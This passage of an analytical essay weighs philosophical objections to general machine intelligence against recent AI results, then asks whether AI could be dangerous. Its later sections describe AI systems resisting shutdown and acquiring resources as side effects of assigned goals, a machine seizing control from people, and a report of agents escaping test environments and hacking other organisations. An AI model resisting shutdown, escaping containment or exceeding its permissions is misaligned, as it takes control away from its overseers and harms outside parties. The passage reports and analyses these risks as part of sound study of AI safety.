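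Longer tasks are harder because mistakes have more time to build up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

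A model with a time horizon of 27 hours succeeds at tasks of that length about half the time, so it would complete three in a row only about one time in eight if nobody corrected its mistakes. Even so, a 27-hour task is more than three working days of programming and involves many decisions that nobody specified in advance, such as which files to read and which error to deal with first. If algorithms can only partly solve the frame problem, as Jaeger and colleagues argue, a partial solution is enough for a great deal of skilled work.

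### New uses for familiar things

None of these results involves the kind of improvisation that Roli and colleagues had most in mind, such as cracking a coconut on an engine block. Psychologists test part of this ability by asking people to think of unusual uses for an everyday object. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (2023), Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers were more creative on average, because people gave more poor ones. The best human answers were at least as good as the chatbots' best.

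A test that asks for uses of rope has two weaknesses. A chatbot may have read about most of the things people do with rope, and the test rewards suggestions whether or not they would work. Yufei Tian and colleagues (2023) addressed the second weakness with MacGyver, a set of over 1,600 household problems. They compared people's solutions with those of language models, including GPT-4, and checked whether the solutions were feasible. People did well on familiar kinds of problem and badly where they lacked specialist knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible solutions. They did better when the researchers had them review their solutions step by step.

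Both studies tested models that are three years old, so their results reveal little about the limits of current ones. But even the old models could suggest new uses for objects, something algorithms were supposedly unable to do. Their mistakes were in judging which suggestions would work, and people make the same sort of mistake when they know little about the materials.

Software provides a stronger example. Suppose a programmer sets aside space for a name of up to 100 characters but forgets to check the length. An attacker who enters 120 characters may be able to overwrite part of the program's memory and take control of the program, a use of the name field that the programmer didn't intend. AI systems have found many flaws of this kind, including the nearly one thousand in the core of Linux that Genewein and colleagues mention. Many of these flaws are probably variations on known types,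 but the same is true of cracking a nut on something hard.

### Where AI systems still do badly

Jaeger, one of the critics, told Brain Inspired in July 2026 that current AI shows plenty of intelligent behaviour if intelligence is only problem solving. He thinks it lacks judgement, which includes finding the problem that is worth solving. In his view a machine can only simulate judgement, because nothing matters to it. He expects companies that replace their staff with AI to discover that it lacks judgement.

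METR's researchers asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Jaeger's theory would explain these results, but so would the way companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and receives a reward for success, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming. It works well there because a computer can check the answers. Nobody can quickly or automatically check whether a new research direction was a good choice. If training is the reason, models should improve as people find better ways to reward good judgement. Kinniment and colleagues report that models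 are already getting better at tasks that are hard to score. This favours the training explanation, though the models could still stall before they match a good researcher.

AI systems also make mistakes that are hard to reconcile with their successes. Mowshowitz recounts that, around the time of the Riemann announcement, someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". When it later reviewed its errors, it decided that the worst was ignoring the obvious clue that someone might be asking because a proof already existed. Jaeger and colleagues would expect this failure to notice what is relevant. But people did badly too. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus were still predicting a proof in about 2035.

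Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected this mixture of brilliance and blunders. Even if the blunders don't rule out general intelligence, they matter to anyone who wants to rely on the system. An employer can plan around an employee's weaknesses because they are usually familiar, but a machine may fail at something nobody thought to check.

AI systems have also struggled with unfamiliar rules, scoring under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. But a low score may not reflect a permanent limit. When the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, the leading models scored in the low single digits, and about a year later GPT-5.5 solved most of it.

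The models also need far more text than a child. Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on that amount. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is more than 100,000 times as many words as a child gets. This would count heavily against the models under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns.

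Children also learn from what they see, and Yann LeCun has pointed out how much data that involves. If each of the two million or so fibres in the optic nerves carries about one byte a second, a child who has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four has taken in about 10^14 bytes. Llama 3's training text comes to roughly 6 × 10^13 bytes, at four bytes per token, so the child has received somewhat more data. But blind children learn to talk without this visual data, so vision can't fully explain why children need so little language. Evolution may account for much of the rest by giving the brain a good starting structure. In that case, the difference reflects how much a system has to learn from scratch and doesn't show that only living tissue can learn efficiently.

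Robots offer the most direct test of the claim about improvised uses, because Roli and colleagues say the limit they describe applies to robots as much as to disembodied programs. In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence presented a robot model, π0.5, that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company described the model as far from perfect and said it was meant to carry out known chores in new settings, not to acquire new skills. Putting plates in an unfamiliar sink requires some flexibility, but much less than finding a new use for the plates. Robots also have much less training data than language models, since people have written down a great deal of mathematics but recorded very little of the pushing, gripping and lifting in housework.

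### Fixed rules and other people's goals

The critics can reply that most of the successes come from what Jaeger and colleagues, borrowing from Savage, call small worlds. Lean's rules determine whether each step in a proof is valid, much as the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal. Marcus similarly says that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult almost everywhere else. Williams suggests that AI may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

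The strict rules of mathematics are a good reason not to infer from a machine's proof that a machine could run a hospital. But Roli and colleagues can't easily use this reason to defend their own argument, because they chose mathematics to show that creative thinking goes beyond algorithms even where the rules are strict. If strict rules make a problem suitable for an algorithm, then Wiles's proof was suitable for one too, and it no longer supports the claim that insight isn't algorithmic.

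Fixed rules also don't determine what is relevant. Lean can reject an invalid step, but at any point in a proof there are unlimited valid steps, and nearly all of them bring the proof no closer to completion. A program that tried them without judging which were promising would never have reached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Near the end of that proof, Claude did most of the judging.

The distinction between small and large worlds doesn't fit the failures very well either. Every environment in ARC-AGI-3 is a small world, with fixed rules and a limited set of actions, but the models of early 2026 did terribly there. They did much better at repairing large pieces of software, where the information is often incomplete and the description of the problem may be wrong. Performance seems easier to predict from whether a system had practised on similar tasks and whether a computer could check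 the results. Both depend on how people train AI systems, not on whether the systems are alive.

The critics have a stronger case about goals. People decided that the Riemann hypothesis and 3-SAT were worth working on, and no AI system cared about either before its training. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is a slight exception. Anthropic had asked for a proof of the whole hypothesis, and it describes the partial result as an unintended by-product that Claude volunteered to write up. This was a modest adjustment of a goal, which is one of the abilities that Roli and colleagues require for general intelligence, but Claude was still working on a project that someone else had given it.

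Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare AI systems with people, who can achieve their goals only in a tiny range of environments. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Our intelligence depends on the right surroundings, but we don't conclude from this that it is an illusion. AI systems succeed in a different and in many ways narrower range of environments, but that range has been expanding quickly.

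### Predictions and results

The table compares what each objection implied about performance with the results up to early December 2026.

| Objection | What it implied machines could not do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Roli and colleagues on insight | Make discoveries like Wiles's | Contradicted by the 3-SAT algorithm, and less clearly by the Riemann proof |
| Roli and colleagues on new uses | Find uses that nobody had specified | Contradicted for suggesting uses and for software, undecided for robots |
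| Jaeger on judgement | Judge which problems are worth solving | Models still do badly, but they are improving |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Cope with anything missing from the training data | Contradicted in mathematics and physics, undecided for open-ended everyday tasks |
| Lucas | Prove a particular statement about itself | Not tested |
| Searle | Nothing, as far as behaviour goes | Not affected |
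| Milinkovic and Aru | Nothing, since their conclusion is about consciousness | Not affected |
| Chirimuuta | Achieve human-like intelligence by copying the brain's methods | Not affected, since current models don't copy them |

The critics whose predictions failed could say that Claude's discoveries only imitate insight. They might be right, but they would then be making a claim about what happens inside the machine, as Searle did about understanding, and no longer predicting that machines will fail at something.

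Landgrebe and Smith could narrow their prediction to say that machines will never manage the parts of life where the problems keep changing and nobody can define success in advance. That prediction could still be true, and METR's results on judgement give it some support. But it allows machines to do much more than Landgrebe and Smith suggested when they wrote that a computer would never have the intelligence of a crow.

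No result that an AI system achieves in mathematics, physics or programming weakens the objections in the last four rows. Lucas's argument, for example, requires only that a machine be unable to prove the statement that Gödel's method constructs for it, and this could be true even of a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis.

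## Whether the danger depends on the claim

Harris says that anyone who doubts superintelligence must find fault with one of his three assumptions. Refuting the one about information processing would make AI safe only if machines then lacked something they needed to do harm. The objections differ about what machines would lack. If Searle is right, machines could act as capably as people and understand nothing. If Penrose or Chirimuuta is right, digital machines face a limit that other hardware might pass. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, machines will always lack some human abilities.

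### Capable machines that understand nothing

Chalmers's argument about superintelligence would hold even if no program understood anything, because he measures intelligence only by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or would produce in other circumstances. Machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would have "a transformative impact on the rest of the world", whether or not they had minds. He believes that a machine with the brain's internal computational structure would also have the brain's understanding, but his argument does not depend on this.

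It is fair to choose a definition of intelligence here because the conclusion is about what machines would do. A bank loses as much money to a forger who can't read the signatures he copies as to one who can. Choosing a definition would be cheating if the conclusion were about minds, and it can't refute Searle.

Searle nevertheless argued in 2014, in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that the lack of a mind removes the danger. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the review. Searle wrote that a machine can't have real malice unless it is conscious, and that computers have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He concluded that they will not rise up and kill us by themselves, though he found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to do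 it.

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, Hibbard (2014) replies that Searle has this backwards, because the danger comes from how machines behave. Searle conceded in the same review that nobody cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly a plane or drive a car.

Software has already done serious damage without malice. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. Bostrom doesn't assume that a dangerous machine would be conscious. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would want to know which moves the computer tends to make, whether or not it was "really" playing chess.

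Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, part of the book's online resources, they argue that even if some part of biological reasoning is very hard to build into a machine, machines could do the same kind of work in a different way. Deep Blue, for example, found winning moves by searching through enormous numbers of possibilities, which isn't how Kasparov found his. In their view, what matters is whether machines can "predict and steer the world".

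One example from chess doesn't show that every kind of work has a second method. Chess has fixed rules and suits fast search, and nobody knows whether anything similar could replace the judgement of a good general. But Searle gives no reason to doubt that it could, since he allows that a machine might match everything a person does. MIRI says the only obvious difference consciousness would make is moral, because people would then have to consider the machine's welfare as well as their own.

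### A limit that other hardware could pass

Chalmers points out that even if Penrose and Dreyfus are right that no computer could reproduce human thought, people might still build an artificial system that could. Penrose thinks the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes, but these are physical, so an artificial device might use them too. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows rules for manipulating symbols, but he allowed that it might work more like a network of simple connected units, which people can also build. Today's leading AI systems are networks of this general kind and run on digital computers, so Dreyfus's point no longer gives much reason to expect a limit even for digital machines.

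Chalmers also counts a person with brain implants that aid thinking as partly artificial. Such a person might become more intelligent than anyone alive today, but Chalmers expects the slow biological part to limit them eventually.

A limit on digital machines would still weaken the argument about danger, which relies heavily on the advantages of being digital. Operators can copy a program exactly and move it to a faster computer, but they might not be able to do either with a device that depended on the physical details of its parts. Quantum physics rules out copying an unknown quantum state exactly, so a machine of the kind Penrose has in mind could be impossible to duplicate. Harris's estimate of 20,000 years of research in a week also assumes electronic speeds, which living neurons can't reach.

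How long this would delay the danger depends partly on how fast the alternatives develop. Neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain, are already on the market. The German company Sparxity says it has built 70,000 chips and installed 12 racks of them (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). Each chip has 152 processor cores and skips unneeded work in AI models. But the cores are ordinary digital processors, so they couldn't get past a limit that applied to all digital machines.

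A chip from Peking University departs further from the usual design by storing data and computing in the same array of memory. Chik's *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (2026) reports that it models some brain structures up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Other designs do small, specialised jobs. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) describes one that identifies emotions from the brain's electrical activity in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy that standard networks use. These gains in speed and efficiency would matter if Chirimuuta is right that cost is the obstacle, but they don't show that the chips can do anything a digital computer can't. Jaeger calls neuromorphic computing "a tiny first step" towards a machine that, like a cell, doesn't separate hardware from software.

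Some companies have started using living neurons in computers. The Australian company Cortical Labs makes a computer called the CL1, which has 200,000 lab-grown human neurons on a silicon chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*. The company has trained such neurons to play the video games Pong and Doom. It has 120 CL1s at a data centre in Melbourne, according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*.

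In August 2026 the company and its partners presented another 20 in Singapore. Each uses about 25 watts, partly for the pumps and temperature control that keep its neurons alive for up to six months. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* points out that the announcement gave no figure for how much work the rack does, so nobody can tell whether it is efficient or just does little work.

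The 140 machines in Singapore and Melbourne have about 28 million neurons between them, less than half the number in one mouse brain. Matching the number in a human brain would take 430,000 machines and nearly 11 megawatts, more than half a million times the power a human brain uses. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips.

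If general intelligence needed hardware like this, the danger Harris describes would probably be much further off than the progress of current AI suggests. It wouldn't disappear, and Jaeger himself predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. A limit on digital machines would also have to be below the level at which they become dangerous. They can already overturn a long-standing assumption of computer science and find security flaws by the hundred, so any limit must be above that, and perhaps above the dangerous level too.

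### Abilities that machines never acquire

Even if machines always lack some human abilities, whatever they are built from, this protects people only if a catastrophe requires those abilities. In Bostrom's scenario, as MIRI describes it, a machine is extremely good at planning and at scientific induction, which means devising and testing predictive models. Depending on the catastrophe, a machine might also need to persuade people, break into computers or design weapons.

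Some of the disputed abilities would make no difference to how dangerous a machine is. A machine doesn't have to see the truth of a statement about its own consistency to design a virus. Skill with physical objects matters more, but a machine with money or persuasive skill could get people to do the physical work. Ma and Narayanan's imagined agent relies on a person in this way.

Judgement is harder to do without. Taking control from people who resist is far from a routine task. No machine has done it before, people would respond in ways that changed the problem, and one failed attempt might alert them. If machines can't cope with situations missing from their training data, as Landgrebe and Smith predict, they would probably fail. If true, this objection would reduce the danger more than any of the others. The results in mathematics and physics count against its broadest form, but nobody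 has a safe way to test it on a task like this.

A single weakness can ruin a complicated plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and a machine has a 95% chance of completing each of nine steps but only a 10% chance of completing the one that needs judgement. The plan works about 6% of the time. If a person with a 95% chance of completing the difficult step takes it over, the plan works about 60% of the time. A permanent gap in what machines can do is therefore poor protection against people who use machines to do harm.

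The critics accept that limited machines can be dangerous. Landgrebe and Smith warn about mass surveillance, about platforms that manipulate what people see and do, and about governments that use social credit systems to enforce political norms. They think "horror stories" about superintelligence distract people from these threats. Jaeger calls for urgent regulation of narrow AI and wants people to be able to tell an algorithm from a real agent. Their warnings don't rule out worse outcomes than the ones they list. A machine used to design a plague, for example, wouldn't need superintelligence or anything close to the full range of human abilities.

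### Whether a dangerous machine needs a will

The objections have the best chance of undermining the argument about danger when they concern motive, because a machine could have every ability it needed and still do nothing if it had no motive. Landgrebe and Smith say that an AI system will never develop a will, because nobody can model the will mathematically. They also deny that machines could evolve one, since people can't recreate the environment or the ancestors that led to human intelligence.

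In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) argues from biology that accounts of how a tool turns into a free agent have "no basis in observation", and that intelligence does not by itself motivate behaviour. He defines free agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. People have observed it only in living things, which must get energy from their surroundings and maintain themselves or die. Jaeger, who bases agency on autopoiesis, says that an algorithm acts on behalf of an agent "or it does not act at all".

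*Machine wanting* (2013) offers a more logical reason. Wants are physical things or events, so pure logic can't produce one. A machine that did nothing but logic might work out how to stay switched on without caring whether it stayed on. This doesn't rule out wants in other kinds of machines, and the paper goes on to look for a physical structure that all goal-directed systems share.

The Decoder quotes LeCun as saying, "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." Steven Pinker similarly argues, in a passage that MIRI reproduces, that goals are separate from intelligence. He attributes human despotism to natural selection in one primate species and sees no reason why clever robots would want to depose their masters.

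If these arguments are right, Harris's comparison of people to ants in the way of a building seems to fail, because a machine that wanted nothing would have no reason to build anything, even if it were far more capable than we are.

### Pursuing a goal without wanting it

A machine can pursue a goal without wanting it in any human sense, because someone has instructed it to or because training has made it behave that way. *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that when Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it reliably steers the world towards some outcome and adapts when obstacles appear, whether or not it has feelings.

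*The Road to Wanting* treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree. A thermostat can keep a house between 70 and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that left a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside. Forty times he moved the cricket a few inches away, and each time she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. A wasp from another colony seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. A system that can predict the results of its actions and search for better ones can get past many more obstacles, and this ability can be described without mentioning a will.

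In a reply that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains how this could become dangerous. People may fail to specify everything they value, and a sufficiently capable system will try to keep running and acquire resources because both help it complete its assigned task. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and switching it off would stop the calculation.

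Russell adds that when an objective depends on only some of the things a system controls, the system will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a factory makes 100 + 0.001w units a day, where w is the number of tonnes of waste it puts in a river, from 0 to 50. If the manager tells a machine to maximise output and forgets to mention the river, the machine will put in all 50 tonnes to make an extra twentieth of a unit a day. Like Knight Capital's software, it does harm without malice.

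LeCun and Pinker could therefore be right that intelligence brings no particular final goal with it, and Bostrom agrees with them. But he argues that some intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals, which would be true for a machine following instructions as well as one with a will. It doesn't follow that every capable machine will take those steps. For example, people might train machines to accept being switched off, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show that this training would fail.

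Training can also produce goals that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* that companies will end up training AI to be persistent, because problems such as curing ageing probably require it. They point to OpenAI's o1 model, which showed such persistence in a computer security challenge even though it was trained to solve general puzzles. They use human evolution as an analogy for unintended goals. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, partly by giving them separate desires, such as for hot meals, and people later invented birth control. The analogy makes the problem plausible but can't show how often it will arise, because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect and correct a system during training.

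However, a system that plans well within a task doesn't always pursue its goal outside that task. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* notes that a chess program plays as though checkmate were its goal. But the program does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board, because it can observe and change only what happens in the game. Similarly, a language model that only answers questions might describe an excellent plan and never act on it.

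This is less reassuring about AI agents, which work for hours on real computers. A blocked website or an interruption from an operator is part of the situation they deal with, as an opponent's move is for a chess program. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

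If machines can never have a will, stories in which they rebel out of pride or resentment are false. Chalmers considers building AI that has no goals of its own, and thinks it might pose fewer risks if a responsible person controlled it. He doubts that this arrangement would last, because people would eventually build machines with abilities like ours, perhaps by emulating brains. On Landgrebe and Smith's view it would last forever, but its safety would still depend on who controlled the machines and whether those people could get the machines to do what they meant.

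Hossaini draws a more worrying conclusion from the biology, that machines might one day acquire the kind of agency living things have and could be dangerous long before they were intelligent. "Dumb bacteria kill more people than smart bombs," he writes. A machine that took energy from its surroundings and built its own replacements could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species that does great damage without planning. He therefore proposes engineering standards that would limit machines' ability to gather their own energy. Regulators could enforce these standards without deciding whether a machine was intelligent or wanted anything.
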